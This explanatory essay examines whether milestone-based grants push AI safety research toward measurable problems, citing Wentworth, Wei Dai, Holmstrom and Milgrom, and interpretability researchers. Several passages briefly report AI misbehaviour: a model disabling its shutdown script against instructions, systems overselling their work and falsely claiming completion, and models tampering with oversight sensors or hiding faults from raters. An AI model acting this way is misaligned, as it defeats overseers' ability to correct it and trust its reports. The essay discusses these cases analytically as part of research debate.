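# Measurable milestones and the streetlight effect in AI safety funding

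## What milestones are and why some safety problems lack them

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Governments, charities and AI companies fund much of it through grants, and they often ask grantees for milestones. A milestone is a result that the funder and grantee agree on in advance, with a date and a test, and payment or continued funding depends on it. For example, "a working prototype by 30 June that passes these forty tests" is a milestone, but "further progress on the prototype" is not, because it sets no date or test.

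Progress on some safety problems can be measured with a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. Other problems have no such number, and a researcher who has to promise one may switch to a problem that does. Critics of milestones think this happens often and call it a streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to see rather than where the thing sought is likely to be. Defenders reply that a funder without milestones cannot tell whether research is making progress.

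### The drunkard's search

The term "streetlight effect" comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk looking for a coin under a lamppost. The drunk says he dropped it a block away but is looking here because there is more light. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the story back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square. That version doesn't suggest he is drunk. The drunk, the policeman and the lamppost all appear in a 1945 joke dictionary that O'Toole also found. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to researchers. He called their habit of searching where the light is better "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the work in behavioural science.

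An ethnographer writing in The New Republic gives the example of researchers who want to know why some children do better at school than others. They mostly study classrooms, although many studies show that what happens outside the classroom matters. Children are easier to study at school, and schools produce large amounts of data while homes do not. Each researcher can make a sensible choice about a single project, and homes still get too little attention.

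The streetlight joke is unfair to researchers in one respect: the drunk knows where he dropped the coin, and they may not know where the important problems are. The Universe of Disco's blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) argues that someone who knows his wallet is in a dark alley deceives himself by searching under the lamp, but someone who has no idea where it is does well to start there, provided he is prepared to search the alley afterwards. So a critic who accuses safety funders of a streetlight effect needs to argue both that money goes to problems where progress is easy to measure and that the important problems probably lie elsewhere. The second claim is a judgement about AI risk, which grant statistics alone cannot settle.

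4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) also defends searching under the streetlight, using physics as its example. Scientists build tools, and someone who needs night-vision goggles to search a dark park should assemble them under a streetlight, where the parts are visible. The argument applies to AI safety if methods developed on measurable problems later work on problems that aren't measurable. Sometimes they may, but the analogy gives no reason to think that they always will.

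### Where measurement enters a grant

A funder can favour measurable work before anyone has written a proposal, through its choice of topics. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, is spending £59 million on a programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In a February 2025 call for software teams under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the agency ruled out paying for "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". This is reasonable for a programme about guarantees, but its effect doesn't show up in the statistics of rejected applications, since researchers whose work is excluded have no reason to apply. A list of topics need not favour what is measurable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) screens applications to its Alignment Project for fit with its priority research areas,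 and whether that favours measurable work depends on what those areas are.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives researchers access to models through its *Safety Research Grants*. When ranking proposals, reviewers consider how likely a project is to succeed given its plan, resources and team. Applicants can meet this criterion more easily if they can say exactly what success would be. For proposals about evaluation, reviewers also consider whether the metrics capture the capabilities they claim to measure, which guards against precise but irrelevant numbers.

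The best-known list of questions for funding applicants is the *Heilmeier Catechism*, used by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote its eight questions. The last is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?" An applicant can have a good answer to another question on the list, "Who cares?", without having any way to check for success.

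Milestones constrain grantees most when the funder ties payments during the work to results. The UK Space Agency's *Template UKSA Low Value Grant Funding Agreement SFA v1.0*, a contract from outside AI, has a "Milestone Payment Plan" and makes funding depend on the grantee completing the agreed deliverables. Under such terms the grantee bears the cost of failure, and so has good reason to promise only what is fairly sure to work. AISI has moved some way from this in its Challenge Fund, which used to pay grantees only when the project was complete and now pays them monthly in arrears. AISI said it made the change to help with cash flow, particularly in small organisations.

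Finally, milestones can inform renewal. The software teams in ARIA's February 2025 call were to work for 27 or 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after the first twelve. ARIA would use milestones to help decide whether to let a team continue, change its direction, or close the project if it saw no viable way forward.

For example, in a later call in June 2025, ARIA invited bids for Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It planned to give a single £18 million grant to a non-profit body, running from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, but abandoned the selection before making an award (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Applicants were to propose a first version of the technical milestones, which the winner and ARIA's programme team would have refined and finalised together at the start of the project. The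 winner would then have reported against the milestones and sent light-touch quarterly reports on progress and costs.

The application form required more measurement than those terms suggest. ARIA wanted quantitative metrics for each of four technical objectives, with a baseline the applicant had established using off-the-shelf tools. It also wanted a forecast of how the metrics would change over the two years, including the effect of general improvements in AI. The forecast matters because those general improvements alone can double a team's score. ARIA had set out the four objectives in a preparatory call that April (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025): building mathematical models of the relevant part of the world, reasoning reliably from those models, verifying that a given plan is safe, and training systems that perform well within the guarantees.

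ARIA was flexible about methods. It encouraged applicants to list many lines of research, knowing that they would drop most of them. The milestones were meant to keep the goals fixed while the methods changed, which suits a project whose goals are already clear.

Under ARIA's template contract, the *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a missed milestone does not in itself stop a payment, because the agency pays the grantee's eligible costs rather than a price per milestone. The contract provides for a quarterly review of the work against a list of "Agreed Outputs". After a review, ARIA may let the grant continue, raise or cut it, redefine the outputs, require remedial work, or terminate the grant. Either side may also end the agreement on 60 days' notice, so ARIA does not need a missed milestone to end a grant. The consequences of missing one therefore depend largely on the judgement of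 the people who run the review, and two programmes with the same wording could treat the same disappointing year quite differently.

### A milestone for each of two projects

Suppose that a team asks for a year's money to make a chatbot harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help which its makers have trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. The team has a fixed set of 500 such prompts, of which 30% work at present. (The project and its figures are invented, as are those of its rival below.) A twelve-month milestone is easy to write:

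*By 31 December, no more than 5% of the 500 prompts succeed under the agreed grading procedure, and the model refuses no more harmless requests than it does today.*

The milestone is met if, at the end of the year, no more than 25 of the 500 test prompts succeed, down from 150. Two people who disagree about everything else in AI safety will get the same count. But the count is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the funder cares about, which is resistance to attacks that people have yet to invent. A model might learn to refuse those 500 prompts and still fail on a new one. The funder can partly address this by improving the existing measure, either by keeping some of the test prompts secret or by paying people to write new attacks.

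A second team wants to find out what it would mean for a system's goals to stay the same as it learns. This matters to developers because a system they have already checked will keep changing if they keep training it. Suppose a medical system has the goal of keeping patients healthy. It reads new studies and stops recommending a drug that it used to recommend. Most people would say that its beliefs have changed and its goal has not. Then it reads about chronic pain and begins to trade length of life against comfort. This could mean that it has learned more about what health is, or that its goal has changed. The team hopes to explain what separates a change in beliefs from a change in goals, and to find out whether the distinction makes sense for a neural network.

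Its first attempt at a milestone might be this:

*By 31 December, deliver a report that defines goal stability and submit it to a major conference.*

The team will meet that target, and so would almost any other team, because a confused definition fills a report as well as a good one does. The milestone is empty. It tests whether the researchers turned up. So the funder sends it back, and the team tries again:

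*By 31 December, show that a model gives the same answers before and after further training to 95% of 1,000 questions about what it prefers.*

This milestone is an improvement because the team could fail to meet it, but it suits a different project. It assumes that a system keeps its goals if it keeps its answers, which is one of the ideas the team set out to examine. The assumption is also doubtful. The medical system might lose marks for having learned that a drug is harmful, even though its goals hadn't changed. A system whose goals had changed could score 100% if it had also learned which answers its examiners like.

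A mathematically minded team might offer to prove a theorem that an agent's goals stay the same however much it learns. In the standard model of rational choice, an agent has a probability P(s) for each possible state of the world s, and a utility function U(a, s) that gives the value of taking action a in that state. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, the sum over all states of P(s) × U(a, s). When the agent learns evidence e, it replaces P(s) with P(s | e), the probability of the state given the evidence, and leaves U unchanged, so the proof takes one line. But the result holds only because the model assumes from the start that beliefs and goals are separate. The proof doesn't show whether anything inside a trained network corresponds to U, which is a large part of what the team wanted to know.

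A more ingenious drafter might write a better milestone. The team may also have a definition good enough to test by the summer, and could use an ordinary milestone from then on. But it cannot write that milestone in January, because it is being funded to work out what to measure.

The jailbreak project is scorable research, which means its success can be judged by an agreed measure, such as a benchmark result. The project on goals is conceptual research, which tries to define a problem, find the right concepts or judge what evidence would mean, and has no agreed measure of success. Many projects contain some of each, and the boundary between the two shifts. The test with 500 prompts depends on someone having first decided what counts as a jailbreak and what counts as a harmful answer.

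### Conceptual, theoretical and long-term research

A project can be conceptual, theoretical or long-term without being the other two. Long-term work, whose benefit lies far off, can have excellent milestones. For example, a study that follows the same people for thirty years can promise to interview nine in ten of them again each spring. Conceptual work can be quick, since someone might show in two weeks that two definitions everybody had treated as equivalent are not. So a funder who offers ten-year grants gives researchers more time, but if the work is still judged by a benchmark score in the tenth year, the team that studies goals is little better off than before.

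Theoretical work proceeds by argument and proof, and parts of it are about as easy to score as research can be. ARIA opened the theory strand of its programme in April 2024, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), set no targets for technical performance, but it required applicants to define their problem by several formal criteria that they could in principle encode in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Applicants also had to name a time-frame and their own criteria for success. ARIA gave the example of a team that sets out to prove three properties of a mathematical construction and counts the proof as success.

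A proof assistant can confirm that the three properties hold, but not that they were the three worth having. ARIA warned that a project's initial problem statement may turn out not to be quite "right", and said the team should then discuss a change of course with the programme's director. ARIA relied on people to judge relevance. Applicants had to make it appear reasonably likely that the best plan for the whole strand might require a solution to their particular problem. Once the work was under way, a biannual confidential survey of grantees would cover whether other teams were using a team's results and whether anyone outside the programme was excited by them. The grantees' answers are evidence of relevance, but people chosen by ARIA for the same programme probably share some of its assumptions about what matters.

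## The case that milestones pull research away from what cannot be scored

Unlike the team that wanted to study goals, the jailbreak team could honestly promise a number in January. One such decision matters little, but critics of milestones worry that if funders favor the project that can promise a number for years, each time for good reasons, people and money will gradually concentrate on problems with measurable results.

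### Who stays in the field

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) uses two imaginary newcomers to explain why most people in that field might end up under the streetlight. Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each has a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report themselves. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she has no way to make progress on it and moves to another subject. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funder keeps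 paying him.

In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives advanced AI. That lack of progress is very hard to measure, while anyone can see that he has produced something. Nobody in the story acts in bad faith. Alice is honest with herself, Bob believes in his work, and most people would want a funder to stop paying for a project with no results.

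A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 100 people enter a field each year, half to work on a hard problem and half on an easy one. Each year the funder renews the grants of only those who had a tangible result, which is 10% of the people on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one. In the long run the field settles at about 56 people on the hard problem and 250 on the easy one, so the hard problem attracts half the newcomers but has only 18% of the researchers. Two in five of those who start on the easy problem reach a fifth year, compared with one in ten thousand of those who start on the hard one, so if the hard problem takes five years to solve, almost nobody will work on it long enough to solve it.

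The calculation would give the same result if the easy problem were the more important one. Wentworth accepts this, and says that under his model the easy things may turn out to be the right things to work on. The streetlight charge therefore also requires showing that the important problems lie elsewhere. Wentworth points to earlier essays on why popular research plans miss the hard parts of alignment, and takes their conclusion as given. Readers who don't share that conclusion have replied that much of this supposed streetlighting is sound prioritisation.

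*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a similar process by simulating competing laboratories in which every researcher is honest. Laboratories that publish more are imitated more and train more students who start their own laboratories, so their methods spread. Because careful work takes longer, methods in the model get worse over time and false findings become more common. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

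They also combined 44 reviews of statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. In the social and behavioural sciences, the average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it showed no sign of rising between 1960 and 2011, although a much-cited paper had called for improvement in 1962. Experts understood this fault and often complained about it, but it survived for half a century in fields that reward publication. The parallel with AI safety is imperfect, because low power is a fault in how scientists study a question, while Wentworth's complaint is about which questions they choose.

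Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers turn to easy problems before any funder has had time to select them. His third character, Carol, who is also working on latent knowledge, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all, but within seconds she can't see how to proceed and turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards by saying that the full problem is impossible, that the easy version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

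Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see ways to make progress where Carol sees none. He does not propose better grant terms, which would do little for her, so his argument is only partly about milestones. A funder who has never written a milestone, but who glances at the list of publications before renewing a grant, will also push Alice off her problem. A formal milestone makes matters worse for her mainly because she has to promise a result before she begins, so she may pick Bob's problem from the start. But Alice did learn something, and a clear account of why her problem is hard could save the next person several months. A funder could choose to count that account as a result.

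The post describes another filter, this one on ideas. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build human-level AI, and consults two clever thinkers about a safety strategy. One holds that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's view can, with some effort, be reconciled with racing, and the company adopts a version of it that favors racing more than the original did. This could happen even if both views were equally easy to test, which is a reason to care who funds safety research, whatever the terms of the funding.

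### Problems that funders overlook

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, distinguishes safety problems that are legible to the people who decide whether to release an AI system from those that are not. With a legible problem, company leaders and government officials can see that it matters and whether anyone has solved it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains open, but may well release one with an illegible problem unsolved. He adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders cannot see, so those problems are more likely to go without money.

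Being legible to outsiders and being scorable often go together, and a benchmark result is one of the easiest ways to show an outsider that a problem exists and is shrinking. But either can occur without the other. Most officials can see why it would be bad for one company to gain control of a government through AI, though there is no agreed score for progress on preventing it. A proof assistant can check a theorem whose importance no official could explain.

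Dai's post gave no examples of illegible problems, partly because readers would tend to dismiss any example as unreal. After many requests, he listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). Several are philosophical, such as metaethics (what, if anything, makes a moral judgement correct) and decision theory (what makes a choice rational). Others concern AI's effects on people, such as the possibility that power granted by AI corrupts its holders, or that AI systems manipulate human values without anyone intending it. He names funders among the audiences who may need help seeing these problems, and doubts that even a maximum effort could make every problem clear to everyone who matters.

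Even people who look for illegible work have trouble finding it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research programmes, was meant to include early and illegible projects. Arb Research concedes that it generally failed to do this, and that its lists "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about. A funder who relied on such a survey to find gaps in the field would miss some of the largest gaps.

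Dai goes beyond the argument about neglect and argues that solving legible problems can do harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a legible problem will take three years to solve and an illegible one five, and that leaders will release a powerful system as soon as they see no open problems. The world then spends two years with a powerful system and an unsolved problem. If extra funding gets the legible problem solved in two years, that dangerous period grows to three. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, which would give leaders a reason to wait.

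Dai anticipates a reply from Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. In Dai's account, Christiano thinks that working on a legible problem may be a prerequisite for working on a less legible one. On this view, aligning today's models builds the knowledge and skill researchers will need for scalable alignment, meaning methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable. Dai questions how much scalable alignment depends on aligning today's models, and how promising the current approaches to scalable alignment are. He also asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

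The reply is stronger for some problems than for others. Practice at training current models plausibly helps people train future ones, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone settle what makes a moral judgement correct. The way people make progress on legible problems can also make illegible ones worse. One commenter on Dai's post thinks this happens often, and gives RLHF as the main example. A model that learns to please its raters might learn to hide its faults from them.

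Other commenters doubt that leaders would wait for any problem to be solved before releasing a system. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler", a very legible failure. If leaders will release a system regardless of what remains unsolved, then solving legible problems sooner doesn't bring the release forward, and the work is simply useful. Dai answers that his argument still applies to any problems that would hold up a release. That is logically sound, but it narrows his claim, perhaps to very few problems.

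Recent AI systems offer some evidence on this point, though it is less clear than it looks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Companies released them anyway. But the post also notes that many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe current systems are well aligned. Leaders who share that belief have failed to see the problem rather than ignored it, which is closer to what Dai would expect.

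Dai compares legible and illegible problems assuming they are otherwise alike, including in how easily people can make progress on them. A commenter objects that they seldom are. Once researchers can demonstrate a failure in a working system, outsiders notice it and experiments become possible, so the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes legible. Dai would have researchers move on at that point if other illegible problems remain.

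Doubts about whether leaders would wait do not undermine Dai's claim that illegible problems are neglected. Funders may overlook these problems even if leaders release every system on the day it is ready, and the argument about milestones depends on that neglect.

### Rewarding one task out of two

A funder that sees both scored and unscored problems clearly, and wants progress on both, can still drive researchers away from the unscored ones by paying for scored work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how this happens. Its first example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such plans expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and would rather pay a fixed salary.

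In the model, a principal, such as a school or a funder, hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot observe the effort, only measures of performance that contain random error, and some tasks may have no measure at all. It pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task by weighing the pay against the burden of the work. The agent also dislikes risk, so the more the pay depends on luck, the more the principal must add to compensate. The principal takes all this into account and chooses the reward that leaves the two of them best off in total.

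Take the case of two tasks, only one of which has a measure. If the measure is free of error, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

*B₁ − D × B₂*

where B₁ is what a little more measured work is worth to the principal, B₂ is what a little more unmeasured work is worth, and D is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured kind. If D is a half and the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the principal should pay half of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured work is more than twice as valuable, the best reward is below zero, and the principal should discourage a task it wants done. Random error in the measure pulls the best reward closer to zero.

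D can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier. Rewarding the measured task then brings in more work on both, so the reward should be higher. In economic terms, this is roughly Christiano's position that work on today's models makes the harder problems easier to work on, so paying for it distorts research less than critics suppose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best reward for measured performance can be zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any such care is worth nothing. If the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless. If the owner penalizes punctuality, the builder makes no effort to finish on time. If the price is fixed, the builder has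 no reason to prefer one use of the hours over another and is willing to divide them as the owner asks. The fixed price is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. An hour on either task must tire the builder equally, so that the builder would move all the effort to whichever task pays a penny more. The unmeasured task must be essential. The builder must also be willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom justify by observing that people enjoy working up to a point.

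That last assumption fits research well, since many scientists would do some of it for nothing. The others are more doubtful. People who are good at building benchmarks may be bad at conceptual work, or dislike it, and won't switch freely between the two. Critics and defenders of milestones disagree about whether conceptual work is essential to AI safety, so a theorem that assumes it is can't settle their disagreement.

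There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. In the electronic components industry, some firms sell through their own employees and others through independent representatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies which found that the best predictor of this choice was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. The harder they thought it was, the more likely the firm was to use its own staff. In the model, employees should have weaker incentives than independent sellers, so that they don't neglect things like customers' goodwill. But firms can use sales figures and comparisons with competitors to discover and correct a bad choice, while a funder of conceptual research may never discover that it has made one.

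### Ten units of effort

An example with invented numbers, simpler than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, shows how large the distortion can be. A researcher has 10 units of effort and spends t of them on scored work and 10 − t on unscored work. The value of the research is √(t(10 − t)), so each kind of work is worth little without the other. The value is highest, at 5, when the researcher splits the effort equally.

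The researcher cares about the value of the research, with weight k, and also receives a reward b for each unit of scored work. So the researcher chooses t to make

*k√(t(10 − t)) + bt*

as large as possible. Call the value of the research V. At the best choice of t, a little more scored work gains as much in reward as it loses in value, which gives t − 5 = (b/k)V. Since V² = t(10 − t) = 25 − (t − 5)², it follows that

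*V = 5/√(1 + (b/k)²)*

The table gives the results for several rewards. Its last column concerns researchers who would work less without a reward.

| Reward per scored unit | Scored work | Unscored work | Value achieved | Effort without reward that would give the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 |
| b = k/10 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 9.95 |
| b = k/2 | 7.24 | 2.76 | 4.47 | 8.9 |
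| b = k | 8.54 | 1.46 | 3.54 | 7.1 |
| b = 3k | 9.74 | 0.26 | 1.58 | 3.2 |

When the reward, b, equals the weight the researcher puts on the research itself, k, unscored work falls from 5 units to 1.46 and the funder loses 29% of the value. At three times that reward, the researcher does almost no unscored work and the funder loses two-thirds of the value. A reward of a tenth of k is nearly harmless, and the funder loses only half of one per cent. The builder's bonus was ruinous at any size because the builder, unlike this researcher, didn't care how the hours were spent. For the researcher, the damage depends on the ratio of b to k, so the same bonus will distort the work of an indifferent researcher far more than that of a devoted one.

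Unlike this reward, a milestone pays only once, when the researcher reaches the target, and further scored work earns nothing. Suppose the payment is worth having and the target takes 8 units of scored work. The researcher does 8, spends the other 2 on unscored work, and produces a value of 4. A target that takes 5 units or fewer causes no distortion. Critics can fairly answer that nobody knows in advance how much work a research target will take, and that a researcher whose salary depends on it will keep plenty of effort in reserve for it. Still, the damage depends a good deal on how much of the grant the milestone uses up.

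The example also favors the critics by assuming that the researcher puts in 10 units of effort with or without milestones. Defenders of milestones expect some researchers to put in less effort without them. A researcher who puts in only E units, and divides them equally, produces a value of E/2. With a reward of b = k and the full 10 units, the value is 3.54, so the reward increases value despite the distortion if effort would otherwise fall below about 7.1 units. A reward of 3k is much harder to justify, since effort would have to fall below 3.2 units without it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much less researchers would do if nobody asked for results.

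Funders have other ways to keep effort up. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that limits on outside activities can replace rewards and are most useful where performance is hardest to measure. A funder of conceptual work might require grantees to give up consulting instead of setting milestones.

In the example the funder gets some value from every unit of effort, but real projects can fail completely. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model scientists who choose both how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. The scientific community rewards them but sees only their results, so it can't tell whether a scientist who found nothing tried something bold or was lazy. To get people to work, it has to reward success more than failure, which makes risky projects less attractive. Very large rewards for great discoveries could make them attractive again, but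 scientists' livelihoods would then depend on luck, and collectively they prefer a safer arrangement that produces less science. In one numerical example, each scientist produces 0.203 units of science when 0.25 was possible.

The 19% loss comes from a model that treats all scientists as alike and gives each of them a single project, so it is not an estimate for any real field. The more useful finding is that if the community can observe effort, it does best to pay scientists who have done the agreed work the same whether they succeed or fail. The bias against risk then disappears, even if nobody can tell how risky each project was. A funder who knew how hard Alice had worked could renew her grant even if her project had failed.

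## The case for requiring measurable progress

A funder can know how hard a researcher works without knowing whether the work is getting anywhere, because diligent people can follow a mistaken idea for years. Defenders of milestones also want a test of progress, for four reasons: researchers need tests to catch their own errors, some problems are ready to be solved and others aren't, a score gives unknown applicants a fair chance, and anyone who spends other people's money should be able to show what it bought.

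### Finding out that an idea is wrong

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how they misjudged their progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They hoped these features would let people understand the activity.

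The team measured success by how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct the original activity. New designs improved the score, but nobody could say how useful the improvement was. The researchers learned far more when they tested the tool on practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly it didn't. The features also did badly at removing knowledge from a model, though they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team cut back this line of research, and doubts that it could have made the decision confidently without such tests.

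This is good evidence that testing is useful, but it doesn't show that every test is. A funder could reasonably have built a milestone on the reconstruction score, and the team might well have met it. Nanda and colleagues therefore ask of any proxy task whether succeeding at it would actually make you believe you had made progress towards the real goal. Both milestones that the goal-stability team drafted would fail this test.

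Researchers can also test claims about what is going on inside a model. The DeepMind team studied a model that was working through maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it not to. From its written reasoning, the model seemed to be confused about whether the maths or the shutdown came first, though its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. If confusion was the cause, a clearer instruction should stop the behaviour. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time.

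The team lets researchers choose the test after a project has begun. A researcher may follow curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether the finding is useful. If no such task turns up, the researcher may extend the period once. Jack Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic is even less strict, valuing objective tasks as a final check but finding them little help along the way. Nanda and colleagues consider that team unusually successful at exploratory work. The argument from feedback is therefore a better reason to require a test by the end of a project than to require the test's details at the start.

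Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older, more ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares this to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values and guessing. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's. But Gao also thinks a field needs good empirical feedback to stay healthy, and he offers ways to measure progress in interpretability. One is to replace part of a network's activity with what a human-readable explanation predicts, and see whether performance suffers. Another is to find the circuit that seems to produce a behaviour, disable everything outside it, and see whether the behaviour persists.

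Interpretability research has advanced by such measures. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen "attention heads" of 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, because the team trains special networks that are easier to understand.

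The strictest measures cannot yet serve as milestones because, as Gao reports, every existing technique scores exactly zero on them. A funder who relied on them would fail every team without learning which was closest. Researchers who use weaker measures have little reason to move to a harder test, since a paper that uses one may look no more impressive than the last. Gao wants the field to value rigour more highly, which depends on people who can recognise it.

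Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by what it allows people to do, and Gao by how faithfully it describes the network, but nobody in this exchange proposes to do without tests. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind approach, argues that researchers cannot keep both standards for long because the practical one will displace the other. A commenter on Gao's post thinks complete understanding is impossible but wants people to keep working toward it, and suspects that the two camps would agree about most of what to do next.

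One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the whole style of reasoning. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, and that some of the field should work from curiosity. But they think curiosity-driven science already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it. Wentworth, who argues that selection favours people with tangible results, thinks nearly the opposite. Both could be partly right if researchers prefer to follow their curiosity but the terms of their grants favour tangible results.

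### Working where progress is possible

A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, those where extra work readily produces progress. Funding even a vital problem is a poor use of money if nobody can make progress on it.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, helped to organise safety research along these lines. He published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with three colleagues in 2021, and the following year he and a co-author rated a list of problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, with up to three points for each. Resistance to adversarial attacks got three for importance and two for tractability, but only one for neglectedness, because many people already worked on it. AI systems that can do moral philosophy got three each for importance and neglectedness, and one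 for tractability. The list could therefore include a philosophical problem, as long as it was open to experiment. The two noted that many other alignment problems had "yet to be concretized", and these were left unscored because they were too vague to compare.

How far to follow tractability depends on what happens if the hard problem stays unsolved. Suppose that AI turns out well only if an easy problem and a hard one both turn out well, with independent probabilities *e* and *h*. The overall chance of success is then

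*P = e × h*

Suppose *e* is 50% and a grant for the easy problem would raise it to 60%. If *h* is 90%, perhaps because the hard problem will probably prove harmless, the grant adds nine percentage points to the overall chance. If *h* is 1%, the same grant adds only a tenth of a point, and the funder would do better to spend the money on the hard problem, even if that raised *h* by only a quarter of a point.

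Much of the disagreement over streetlighting is about the size of *h*. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person complains that whole areas of safety research no longer aim to solve misalignment. Another answers that most people don't believe everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. A third doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but expects piecemeal work to greatly reduce the risk. Funders can't use a benchmark to determine which of them is right.

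Another argument for starting with easy problems when *h* is low is that they may lead to the hard one. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which was a scaled-up GPT-2, which used an existing network design. Each step was modest, and nobody in 2014 could have built ChatGPT directly. If alignment needs ideas far beyond anyone's present reach, researchers have to start with the nearest step and accept that most such steps will lead nowhere. This is a reasonable answer to people who want everyone to attack the hard problem immediately. But language model developers could take as many steps as they needed, whereas alignment researchers have to succeed before AI systems become too powerful to correct.

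The reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* also cites Gao's remark that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. If so, having many researchers working on easy problems doesn't prove that a field is failing. It matters more whether the few who do good work can keep their grants.

### The competition that revived speech research

Without an agreed score, a funder has to rely on judgement, and people tend to favour those they already know. AI research in the United States was funded this way for decades. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) tells its history from 45 interviews, archives and publication data. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed DARPA's early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million, and for the next three decades leading researchers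 at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. One recipient, Edward Feigenbaum, recalled that the students of a handful of famous men were "in" and everybody else was out. The same small circle helped DARPA plan what to fund next.

DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. Grantees kept a code of silence to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the managers, who relied on signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

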